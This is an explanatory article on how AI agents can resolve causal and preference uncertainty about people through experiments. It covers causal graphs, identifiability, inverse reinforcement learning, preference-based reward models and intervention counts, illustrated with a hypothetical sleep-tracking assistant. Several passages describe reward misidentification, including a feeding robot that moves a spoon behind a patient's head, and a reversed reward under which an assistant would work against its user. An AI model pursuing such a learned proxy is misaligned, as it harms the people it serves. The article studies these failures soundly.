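# How Cheaply and Safely AI Agents Can Experiment to Resolve Causal Uncertainty about Humans

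## Causal graphs, interventions and the limits of observation

An AI agent that works with people has to predict the effects of its actions, but its observations often fit several causal explanations. It can resolve some of this uncertainty by experiment, changing one thing and watching what happens. When that thing is part of somebody's life, the experiment burdens that person and may harm them. Work in statistics, machine learning and research ethics is relevant to how few such experiments an agent needs, how mild they can be, and what permission they require.

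In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant on a phone can read its user's sleep tracker and a short daily mood report. Its log covers 200 days, with one entry per day for each of three variables, late-night use of the assistant (U), short sleep (S) and low mood (M). Every pair of variables is correlated, even among days with the same value of the third. Because each variable has only one entry per day, the log does not show whether a low mood came before or after a late session.

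| | Days | Days with low mood |
|---|---|---|
| No late use, full sleep | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| No late use, short sleep | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Late use, full sleep | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Late use, short sleep | 80 | 48 (60%) |

The user was low on 70 of the 200 days, or 35%, but on only 16 of the 100 days without late use. Whether the assistant should stop answering after eleven at night depends on the cause of this difference, and the log fits two explanations equally well. Late sessions may reduce the user's sleep and worsen their mood. Or the user may open the assistant because the day was already bad, in which case stopping would only take away some company.

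### Observing and intervening

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. If late sessions shorten sleep, the graph has an arrow from U to S, and U is a "parent" of S. Blondel (2023) argues in *Causal Discovery and Prediction* that apparent loops usually disappear on a fine enough time scale. Low mood and late nights, for example, seem to cause each other, but day by day, Monday's mood affects Monday's late session, which affects Tuesday's mood.

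An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer determine it. Locking the assistant at eleven is an intervention on U. Whatever normally drives the user to it (a bad night, boredom, something nobody recorded) no longer affects U, but U still affects everything downstream. In *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (a DAG is a loop-free graph of this kind), Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya (2022) let an intervention set several variables at once. They call it "atomic" when it sets only one, and treat plain observation as an intervention that sets nothing.

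The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two apart. P(M | U = 0) is the frequency of low mood on days when the user happened to stay off the assistant. P(M | do(U = 0)) is the frequency there would be if something outside the user's life kept them off it every day. The log gives 16% for the observed frequency. The other number depends on the graph. Suppose that short sleep causes both late use and low mood, and that late use also lowers mood. Locking the assistant then leaves sleep as it was, short on half of all days, and the calculation has to average over sleep as it is in the whole log:

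P(M | do(U = 0)) = P(full sleep) × 10% + P(short sleep) × 40% = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

The observed 16% is too hopeful under this graph, because days without late use were mostly days of full sleep to begin with.

### Six graphs behind one log

A log provides information about the causal graph only through its conditional independences. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. If late use lowers mood only by shortening sleep (U → S → M), late use doesn't help predict mood among days with equal sleep. The same is true if sleep affects both late use and mood (U ← S → M), or if mood affects sleep, which then affects late use (U ← S ← M), so this independence can't distinguish between the three graphs. It does distinguish them from U → S ← M, where late use and low mood both affect sleep. In that graph,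 late use and low mood are unrelated overall but become related among days with equal sleep, because if a short night didn't follow a late session, low mood becomes a more likely explanation.

Inferring a causal graph from independences requires assumptions, and Choo and colleagues adopt the standard ones. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, which are unobserved variables that influence two observed ones and make them move together. A job with rotating night shifts, for example, could produce the assistant's whole log even if there were no arrows between U, S and M. They also assume the Markov condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, this condition means that once a variable's parents are known, no other variable helps to predict it except its descendants, the variables downstream of it. The encyclopedia also reports a proof by Pearl and Thomas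 Verma that the condition holds whenever the unrecorded influences on each variable are independent of one another, which they are not when there is a hidden common cause.

The remaining assumption, faithfulness, is that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph rather than from coincidence. Suppose late sessions lowered mood through lost sleep and raised it by the same amount through company. Late use and mood would then look unrelated even though late use affects mood. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) cites a proof that, in networks of yes-or-no variables, the parameter settings that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost never violate it. The paper adds that this does not rule out violations in practice. All of these assumptions are less likely to hold for people than for most machines.

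Even if every assumption holds, observational data can only narrow the possible causal graphs to an equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third.

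No two variables in the assistant's log are independent, even given the third. A graph with a missing arrow would imply an independence, so every pair must have an arrow between them. This rules out 19 of the 25 loop-free graphs on three variables. The other six correspond to the 3! = 6 ways of ordering the variables, with an arrow from each variable to every later one. These graphs have no unlinked pair, so they all pass the test of equivalence. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) proved more generally that for typical data on n variables without independences, all n! orders fit the same observations but imply different effects of interventions. With ten variables, there are 3,628,800 such orders.

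The six orders lead to different forecasts and advice from the assistant. The table shows how often the user would be low if the assistant locked itself every night, and if the user somehow got full sleep every night. The current rate is 35%.

| Causal order | Low mood with no late use | Low mood with full sleep | Better for mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, S, M | 16% | 20% | Lock the assistant |
| U, M, S | 16% | 35% | Lock the assistant |
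| S, U, M | 25% | 14% | Improve sleep |
| S, M, U | 35% | 14% | Improve sleep |
| M, U, S | 35% | 35% | Neither |
| M, S, U | 35% | 35% | Neither |

If mood comes first, the assistant would do better to look for whatever is making the user unhappy. The last two graphs differ only in whether late use shortens sleep.

Another year of logging would make the percentages in the first table more precise, but it would not rule out any of the six rows in the second. The order is not identifiable from observation, meaning that no amount of observational data determines it uniquely. Emadi built a family of models in which passive data carry no information about which of 2^(m²) possible graphs is the true one, so no learner can recover the effects of interventions with a probability above 1 in 2^(m²). Assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can make the graph identifiable from observation. For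 example, this holds if every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that does not follow a bell curve, but that is a strong assumption to make about a person's moods.

### Why an agent needs the graph

An agent could perhaps do without causal knowledge and rely on patterns that have worked before. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this cannot succeed for an agent that has to cope with enough kinds of change. Their agent faces a task with one decision and one utility, a number that scores the outcome. It sees some of the variables in its environment and follows a policy, a rule from what it sees to what it does. Then the environment shifts, because something has intervened on one or more variables. The agent learns which intervention σ took place and replies with a policy for the new conditions. Its regret is the utility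 it loses, on average, compared with the best policy for that shift, and the theorem concerns agents that keep this loss below some bound δ for every shift:

expected utility of the agent's policy under σ ≥ expected utility of the best policy under σ − δ

If δ is zero, then for almost all such tasks the agent's policies determine the complete causal graph, with its probabilities, over every variable upstream of the utility. If δ is small but positive, they determine an approximate causal model. The error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak arrows may be missing. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

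The proof locates the points at which the agent's decision flips. Suppose the assistant chooses a cheerful or a gentle greeting each morning and scores 1 if it suits the user's mood, 0 if not. Someone tells it that the phone was locked overnight with probability q, and that otherwise something has certainly made the user low. Write g for the chance of a good mood after a locked night. A cheerful greeting then scores q × g on average and a gentle one 1 − q × g, so the best choice changes at q = 1/(2g). The table above gives three candidates for g, 84%, 75% and 65%, which put the flip at 0.60, 0.67 and 0.77 respectively. An assistant that flips anywhere else loses points for some values of q, so if an assistant never loses points, g can be calculated from where it flips. Ceriscioli and Mohan do a similar calculation in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision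 Tasks*, where a flip at 5/7 implies a probability of 0.7. The full proof repeats this step for one variable after another, moving upstream from the utility.

The premises are demanding. The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as setting it to a constant. The variables must include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the utility function must be known in advance. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but never its average.

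A further premise, that the decision must not influence the utility through the environment, fits assistants badly. A greeting that doesn't affect the user's mood satisfies it, but much of what an assistant does is like advice to go to bed, which works by changing what the user does. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction. However, in the earlier workshop version, the procedure for recovering the graph takes as input the probabilities with which variables respond directly to the decision. For an assistant, these describe the user's immediate reactions to it, which may be exactly what the assistant is unsure about.

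The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to detect a shift with their own senses, whereas the agent in the theorem is told about it directly. Richens and Everitt make the good reply that unannounced shifts are harder to handle, so they require at least the knowledge that announced shifts do. The post also objects that the theorem concerns behaviour. An observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's policies, but the agent may not store or consult such a model. That is right, but the agent must still have got the information somehow, which is what matters for the question of experiments.

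Less versatile agents need less causal knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue many multi-step goals in an environment that stays the same. Such an agent must have learned how likely each next state is, given the present state and its own action, but it need not know whether one variable causes another at the same moment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reached a similar result for agents that need only do well on average and may choose at random. An assistant with a fixed set of actions and a user whose life never changed could therefore learn how locking the screen affects the user's mood without learning how sleep affects it. It would then not know what to expect if the user started taking sleeping pills or moved to a night shift. The argument for learning the causal graph is stronger when change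 is more likely, and it is usually safe to expect change in a person's life.

The theorem concerns what a robust agent has learned, not how it learned it, so the agent need not run experiments itself. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor cannot make random decisions there to see what happens, and has to arrive with the causal knowledge, much of it from other people's trials. An assistant might likewise draw on published sleep studies, or on a week when an outage happened to lock every phone. But Richens and Everitt also point out that no training will produce a causal model that the training data do not identify. With only its 200-day log, the assistant cannot become robust in their sense. Narrowing down the six graphs requires an intervention or an assumption that rules some of them out.

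### How people respond and what they want

The discussion so far concerns uncertainty about how people respond to interventions. An assistant can also be uncertain about what people want, but the theorem assumes a known utility function. Suppose the assistant established that the true order is U, S, M and that locking itself at eleven would cut low mood from 35% of days to 16%. The user might still prefer the late conversations. To decide whether to lock itself, the assistant needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and serves as its model of what the person wants, and the graph of U, S and M does not contain one.

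Richens and colleagues describe environment, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, infers the goal from the policy and the environment. With a human user, the assistant sees only behaviour, which is the policy. Someone who stays up late on their phone may prefer to do so, or may not know how it affects their mood, and the log would look the same in either case.

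## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

When an assistant infers goals from behaviour, as when it infers a causal graph from a log, several answers can fit the data, and more data of the same kind does not help. This happens even if the user always makes the best choice. Suppose a user goes to bed at eleven every weekday. They may enjoy late conversations (worth 2 points) but hate being tired the next morning (−3). Or they may slightly dislike the conversations themselves (−1) and not mind being tired. Either way, staying up is worth −1 and going to bed is worth 0, so the user goes to bed. The two reward functions lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change. On the night before a holiday, when the user can sleep in, they would stay up under the first reward function but still go to bed at eleven under the second.

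Such pairs can be built by giving every state of the world an arbitrary number. The new reward for an action is the old reward plus the number of the state it leads to, discounted for delay, minus the number of the present state. (In the example, being tired gets −3 and everything else gets 0.) Over a sequence of actions, the added and subtracted numbers cancel out, so the best choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that one person's behaviour identifies the reward function only up to changes of this kind, even if the learner knows how the person chooses and how much they discount the future.

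### One behaviour, many goals

People also make mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes people choose well would infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. The more sensible explanation is that the student underestimated the work.

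*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the link between goals and behaviour as a planner, a function p that turns a reward function R into a policy π = p(R). The AI agent sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the AI agent then does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any agent could lose.

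The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Since every pair that fits also produces the behaviour, no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come very close to that limit:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
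- The person wants only to do, at each moment, whatever they in fact do.
- The person wants only to avoid doing what they in fact do, and always picks the worst option.

A more dangerous alternative is to put a minus sign in front of both the correct planner and the correct reward function. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. An assistant that adopted this pair would work to give the user the opposite of what they want.

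Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be more complex to show that simplicity favours the absurd pairs, but they only conjecture that it is. They point out that the sensible pair must contain the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple recipe for separating goals from mistakes.

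One reply is that these arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than human behaviour, which is itself very complicated. If brains contain something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may consist of exactly those two parts. The absurd pairs would have to include that program and add a little to it, so they would be slightly longer. This is a good reply if the brain does divide in that way, which nobody knows. Even then, it does little to rule out the reversed pair. Two minus signs take only a few bits to write, and each extra bit only halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so the reversal would remain a serious possibility.

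Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Knowing how a person makes a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both fit her call. A program for Alice's decision would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, but nobody has such a program for a human being.

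Shah and colleagues tested how well rewards can be inferred from behaviour under a few assumptions. The first was that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That still allows the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true rewards for some tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, navigated a grid, then used it to infer rewards from behaviour. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about biases.

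Even knowing exactly how a person is biased may not be enough to infer what they want from their behaviour. For example, an assistant might be meant to plan more patiently for its user than the user does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that under certain conditions, every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same impatient behaviour but a different patient plan.

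### When users rate answers to their own questions

Developers of language models often learn preferences from ratings instead. A user writes a prompt x, sees two replies y and y′, and picks one. The developer then fits a reward model r to the choices, usually with the formula

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and replies as a treatment and the choice as its outcome. The developer wants to know what a user would choose if given any prompt and any replies. The data show only what users chose for prompts that they had mostly written themselves.

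Their example is a medical chatbot. Experts ask more specialist questions than other users do and also like technical answers more. To add hypothetical numbers, suppose experts prefer the technical reply 80% of the time and other users 20%, whatever the question.

| | Experts choosing the technical reply | Others choosing the technical reply | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist questions | 72 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 74% |
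| Everyday questions | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 26% |

Expertise is a hidden common cause of the question a person asks and the reply they choose, and the question itself has no effect on the choice. A model that sees only the text will wrongly learn that specialist questions call for technical replies. It will then give a technical reply to a patient who asks a specialist question about a new diagnosis, although there is an 80% chance that the patient would prefer the plain one. If the chatbot's developer assigned questions to raters at random, about 50% would choose the technical reply for either kind of question. That would remove the false effect of the question, but the average would not describe the preferences of either experts or non-experts.

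Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list five assumptions that developers can use to draw causal conclusions from ratings.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one this user would make if given this prompt and these replies. |
| Unconfoundedness | No unrecorded factor affects both the texts a user sees and the user's preferences. |
| Positivity | Every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing. |
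| Latent sufficiency | A set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, captures everything in the texts that affects the reward. |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. |

The first three assumptions are enough to interpret the observed percentages as causal effects. But no dataset comes close to covering all possible texts, so in practice the last two assumptions must replace positivity. Even then, the ratings identify only the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt. The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several different environments may allow weaker ones.

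Unconfoundedness fails in the chatbot example. Recording each user's expertise would fix this, but only if both groups see every kind of text. The ten specialist questions from other users are therefore very valuable, because without them the data would contain no evidence of what those users want when they ask such a question.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on a public dataset in which some ratings concern how helpful a reply is and others how harmless it is. They gave their models each rater's objective and varied how often the type of prompt matched it. When the two always matched, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose as mismatched examples became more common. Models designed to separate the features of the text from the rater's objective also did better, but this design could not make up for a complete lack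 of mismatched examples. Collecting such examples is a mild experiment, since it only requires asking users to judge answers to questions that somebody else wrote.

### Features that accompany what people value

A reward model can also mistake a feature that merely accompanies good outcomes for what makes them good. Evidence for this was mostly anecdotal when Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate 52,326 pairwise preferences between robot movements of varying quality. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

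| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models predicted preferences very well, but the robots trained on them performed badly. In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so a spoon further back was usually closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward moving the spoon backwards, and the robot moved it towards and even behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points and proper feeding only 124, so the fault was in the reward and not in the robot's training. Removing irrelevant features, such as joint angles, from the model's input greatly improved the robot's performance in the reaching task. But developers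 often don't know which features are irrelevant to people's preferences.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later found a similar weakness with text. They scored replies by a known rule, weighting truthfulness one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. On replies where the two tended to conflict, reward model accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On new replies that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem.

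Both studies calculated preferences from a formula, so the answer could be checked. With real users, a developer could separate the features by intervention, for example by showing a user a truthful reply that ignores an instruction beside an untruthful one that follows it. The user would then have to spend time reading two replies.

### Choosing the environment in which a person acts

A learner that watches a person's behaviour can also experiment by changing the circumstances in which the person acts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such experiments could make the reward function identifiable. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many experiments a learner would need. Their model has d states, each with an unknown reward, and a person who always chooses optimally.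 In each experiment, the learner picks an environment, which fixes where every action leads, and sees what the person would do in each state.

No experiment can remove all ambiguity about what a person wants. Adding the same amount to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes a choice, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it only a matter of units. That is reasonable for one person, but an assistant that serves a couple could not tell from such scores whose sleep matters more. Experiments also cannot rule out that a person is indifferent to everything, because such a person might do anything. A well-chosen environment can remove the remaining ambiguity, which Amin and Singh call experimental.

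The algorithm first looks for the best and worst states. It pairs the states and lets the person either stay in a state or move to its partner, which shows which of the two the person prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. For d states, finding the best one therefore takes about log₂ d experiments, and finding the worst takes about as many again.

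The algorithm then gives the worst state a reward of 0 and the best a reward of 1, and locates the others in between. In each remaining state s, the person can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 − α, so an optimal chooser stays if

R(s) > 1 − α

If the person takes the gamble at α = 0.5, R(s) is at most 0.5, and the next experiment tries α = 0.75. Each experiment halves the remaining range for every state at once, so reaching an accuracy of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) experiments. The total number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε). With 16 states and an accuracy of 1/32, the total is 4 + 4 + 5 = 13. With 1,024 states and the same accuracy, it is only 10 + 10 + 5 = 25.

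These numbers are counts of environments, and the person has to make many more choices than that. With 16 states, they make 100 choices: 15 comparisons to find the best state, 15 to find the worst, and 5 choices in each of the other 14 states. The learner must also be able to make any action lead to any state. For the user of a sleep assistant, that would include choices that really risk their worst kind of night. Amin and Singh themselves call such control unrealistic.

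They therefore also consider a learner that chooses from a fixed set of environments. It follows an adaptive design, meaning that it chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The learner keeps track of all reward functions that fit the choices so far. For each environment, it calculates the volume of these reward functions that each possible response would rule out. It then picks the environment whose least informative response would rule out the most.

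This greedy method looks only one step ahead, but its performance is guaranteed because experiments have diminishing returns. The more the learner already knows, the less a given result can rule out. If the best possible strategy is sure to rule out a volume V* with n experiments, the greedy method gets within ε of V* with n × ln(V*/ε) experiments. In the worst case, it needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy to come within 1% of V*, which is a lot when each experiment disrupts somebody's evening.

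In simulations, an agent moved around a grid of 100 squares, and the learner could add walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error in any square's value averaged 0.27 points. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy learner had reached after 16 mazes. With a single maze, the error never fell below 5.

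Trying to rule out as many reward functions as possible can waste experiments on differences that never affect a decision. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead pick the environment in which a learner acting on its present beliefs would expect to lose the most. One of their mazes had three goals, and in a fixed layout the demonstrator always walked to the nearest. Their method located all three goals by choosing three layouts and observing two attempts at each. Random layouts did not reveal all three, and some were impossible to solve, which would waste a human demonstrator's time. The advantage was less consistent in simulated robot tasks. When tested under new conditions, a swimming robot reached 69% of expert performance using rewards learned from chosen environments, against 53% using rewards learned from random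 ones, but random environments did slightly better for a hopping robot and a running robot.

### People who choose badly or are still learning

All these methods assume that the person chooses optimally or nearly so. In Amin and Singh's search, one wrong choice discards the half of the range that contains the true reward. The learner can manage random slips by repeating each choice. If the person slips one time in ten, offering each choice three times and going with the majority cuts the error rate to about 3%, but increases the number of choices from 100 to 300.

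Systematic mistakes do not average out. A user who cannot resist late conversations will choose them in every environment that offers them, so further experiments will only make the assistant more confident that it should keep the user up. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise point out that no set of environments can distinguish the reversed planner and reversed reward function from the correct pair, because both pairs predict the same choices in every environment.

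People may also not yet know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice between options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, whose average rewards are unknown at first. In each round the person proposes an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. Only the person experiences the reward, so the robot has to infer it from the person's later proposals.

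If the person already knows their preferences but sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot can choose whichever option they have proposed most often. Its total loss stays finite however long the task goes on. With a person who is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose a user knows that late conversations are mildly pleasant, and has tried reading in bed only once, on a bad night. They keep asking for conversations, the assistant keeps providing them, and neither finds out that reading is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks, a robot and a learner have a positive probability of getting stuck in this way.

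The robot can prevent this by experimenting on the person's behalf. It keeps pulling every arm at increasingly long intervals, and otherwise pulls the arm the person proposes most. If the person most often proposes the arm with the best average so far, the two eventually settle on the best arm. The experiments help here because the person learns from them, and their choices then reflect what they learned.

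When a robot helps a person choose, informative choices can matter more than good ones. In one setup, the person proposes which slot-machine arm to pull and the robot makes the final choice. Someone who repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a disappointment would, if left alone, keep returning to bad arms. But the robot can infer from each proposal whether the last pull paid off. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, such a person and a robot together lost 3.5 rewards compared with always pulling the best arm, close to the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted strategy.

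To help, the robot needs a roughly correct idea of how the person learns. One simulated person usually chose the arm that had done best so far. A robot trained for this kind of learner raised their total reward over the 50 rounds by 2.1, while a robot trained for people who already know their preferences lowered it by 4.0. The model also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed as they try the arms and learn what they enjoy. An assistant would have to infer what a real user enjoys, how they choose and how they learn, all from the same choices.

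## How many interventions settle a causal graph

An agent can also experiment to find out how people respond to its actions. The sleep assistant's log left six possible causal orders for late use (U), short sleep (S) and low mood (M), and one or two interventions would show which is right. With more variables, the number of interventions needed depends on how many pairs are linked, how many variables the agent may set at once, and whether it sees each result before choosing the next intervention.

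Most of the theory counts ideal interventions, which set their variables exactly, cut off all the usual causes of those variables and yield unlimited data. A single one could therefore take months with a real person. The theory also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and, usually, that the agent already knows from observation which variables are linked.

### What one intervention reveals

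Suppose the assistant tosses a coin each night to decide whether to lock itself. The coin now determines U, so only U's outgoing arrows still work. U and M were linked in the log, so one directly causes the other. If mood responds to the lock, the direct arrow runs from U to M. This holds even if the response came through sleep, because an arrow from M to U would then close a loop. If mood does not respond, the arrow runs from M to U.

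In general, an intervention reveals the direction of every link between a variable it sets and one it doesn't. It reveals nothing directly about a link between two variables it sets, because neither can then influence the other. For two variables it doesn't set, the agent sees only the kind of association already visible in the log.

Known arrows can then imply others. Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions*, list four such rules, which the philosopher Christopher Meek introduced. Two of them do most of the work:

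- If A causes B, B causes C, and A and C are linked, then A causes C. The opposite arrow would make a loop.
- If A causes B, B and C are linked, and A and C are not, then B causes C. Otherwise two arrows from unlinked variables would meet at B, and the agent would have recognized that pattern in its log.

All three variables in the assistant's log are linked to each other, so only the loop rule applies. Locking the assistant at random has four possible results.

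| Response to the lock | Orders that remain |
|---|---|
| Sleep and mood both change | U, S, M or U, M, S |
| Only mood changes | S, U, M |
| Only sleep changes | M, U, S |
| Neither changes | S, M, U or M, S, U |

If late use is in the middle of the true order, one intervention is enough. When only mood changes, for example, sleep causes late use and late use causes mood, so sleep must also cause mood. If late use comes first or last, the link between sleep and mood still has no direction, and the assistant needs a second intervention, such as getting the user to bed on time on random nights. When all six orders are equally likely, each variable has a one in three chance of being in the middle, so the expected number of interventions is the same whichever variable the assistant sets first:

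1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3

The assistant cannot set the user's mood directly, but it can set late use and sleep together, flipping a separate coin for each. This reveals the directions of their links with mood, the same directions that setting mood would reveal. When an agent already knows which variables are linked, setting a group of variables always reveals the same directions as setting all the others instead.

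### One variable at a time

The traditional way to test whether X directly causes Y is to vary X while holding everything else constant. This becomes impractical with many variables. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) calculates that ten genes with three levels of activity each could require 45 × 3⁸ = 295,245 experiments, because there are 45 pairs of genes and 3⁸ ways to fix the other eight. The paper proves that nine experiments are enough if the experimenter randomizes one gene at a time and lets the rest vary.

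An agent with a log needs at most N − 1 experiments, because it can set every variable except one, each in its own experiment. Each experiment reveals the direction of every link at the variable it sets. The remaining variable needs no experiment because it is linked only to variables the agent has set. If N is at least three, N − 1 experiments are also enough for an agent without a log, because each experiment shows which of the other variables are linked to one another.

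No method that sets one variable at a time can guarantee fewer interventions. Suppose an agent has set all but two variables, and those two cause all the others. Nothing it has set affects either of them, so it cannot tell which of the two causes the other. An adaptive design has the same worst case, which is 19 interventions for 20 variables that are all linked to each other.

This takes very bad luck, because every intervention has to hit the first or last variable among those whose order is still unknown. An intervention nearer the middle splits the group. The variables that respond come later in the order, those that don't respond come earlier, and the loop rule directs every link between the two groups. The agent can then deal with each group separately. If E(n) is the expected number of interventions for n fully linked variables in a random order, then

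E(n) = 1 + (1/n) × the sum, over positions i from 1 to n, of [E(i − 1) + E(n − i)]

where E(0) and E(1) are both zero. The solution for two or more variables is E(n) = (2n − 1)/3. That gives 5/3 for three variables, as before, and 13 for 20. An agent that picks at random among the unresolved variables gets this average whatever the true order is.

Even with the best luck, an agent needs at least ten interventions for these 20 variables. No variable lies between two neighbours in the true order, such as the seventh and eighth, so the loop rule can never direct the link between them, and the agent must set one of the two. The 20 variables form ten separate pairs of neighbours (the first and second, the third and fourth, and so on), and each pair needs its own intervention.

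### Many variables at once

An agent that can set several variables at once needs far fewer interventions. With 20 variables, setting one tests the direction of 19 of the 190 pairs, while setting ten tests 10 × 10 = 100. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) uses repeated halving to show that about log₂ N experiments are enough for N variables.

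One way to do this is to number the variables from 0 to 19 and write each number with five binary digits. The first intervention sets every variable whose first digit is 1, the second sets every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some intervention sets one variable and not the other. Five interventions therefore determine the direction of all 190 links. Four are not enough in the worst case, where each intervention leaves unknown every link between two variables that were both set or both not set. The largest group of variables whose links to each other are all unknown then shrinks at best from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five interventions.

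Mathematicians call such a plan a separating system, which *New metrics and search algorithms for weighted causal DAGs* (2023) defines as a collection of sets such that, for every pair of elements, at least one set contains exactly one of the two. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) used existing results about these systems to construct optimal sets of experiments. Shanmugam and colleagues proved that, for fully linked variables, even an adaptive design needs a separating system in the worst case, as researchers had suspected. Their proof covers any deterministic method, with any limit on the number of variables per intervention.

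They also proved a lower bound that holds even for random methods. An agent must set one variable from each pair of neighbours, so it must set at least n/2 variables in total. If it can set at most k at a time, it needs at least n/(2k) interventions. The table shows both results for 20 fully linked variables.

| Most variables set at once | Interventions in the worst case, best non-random method | Lower bound for any method |
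|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |

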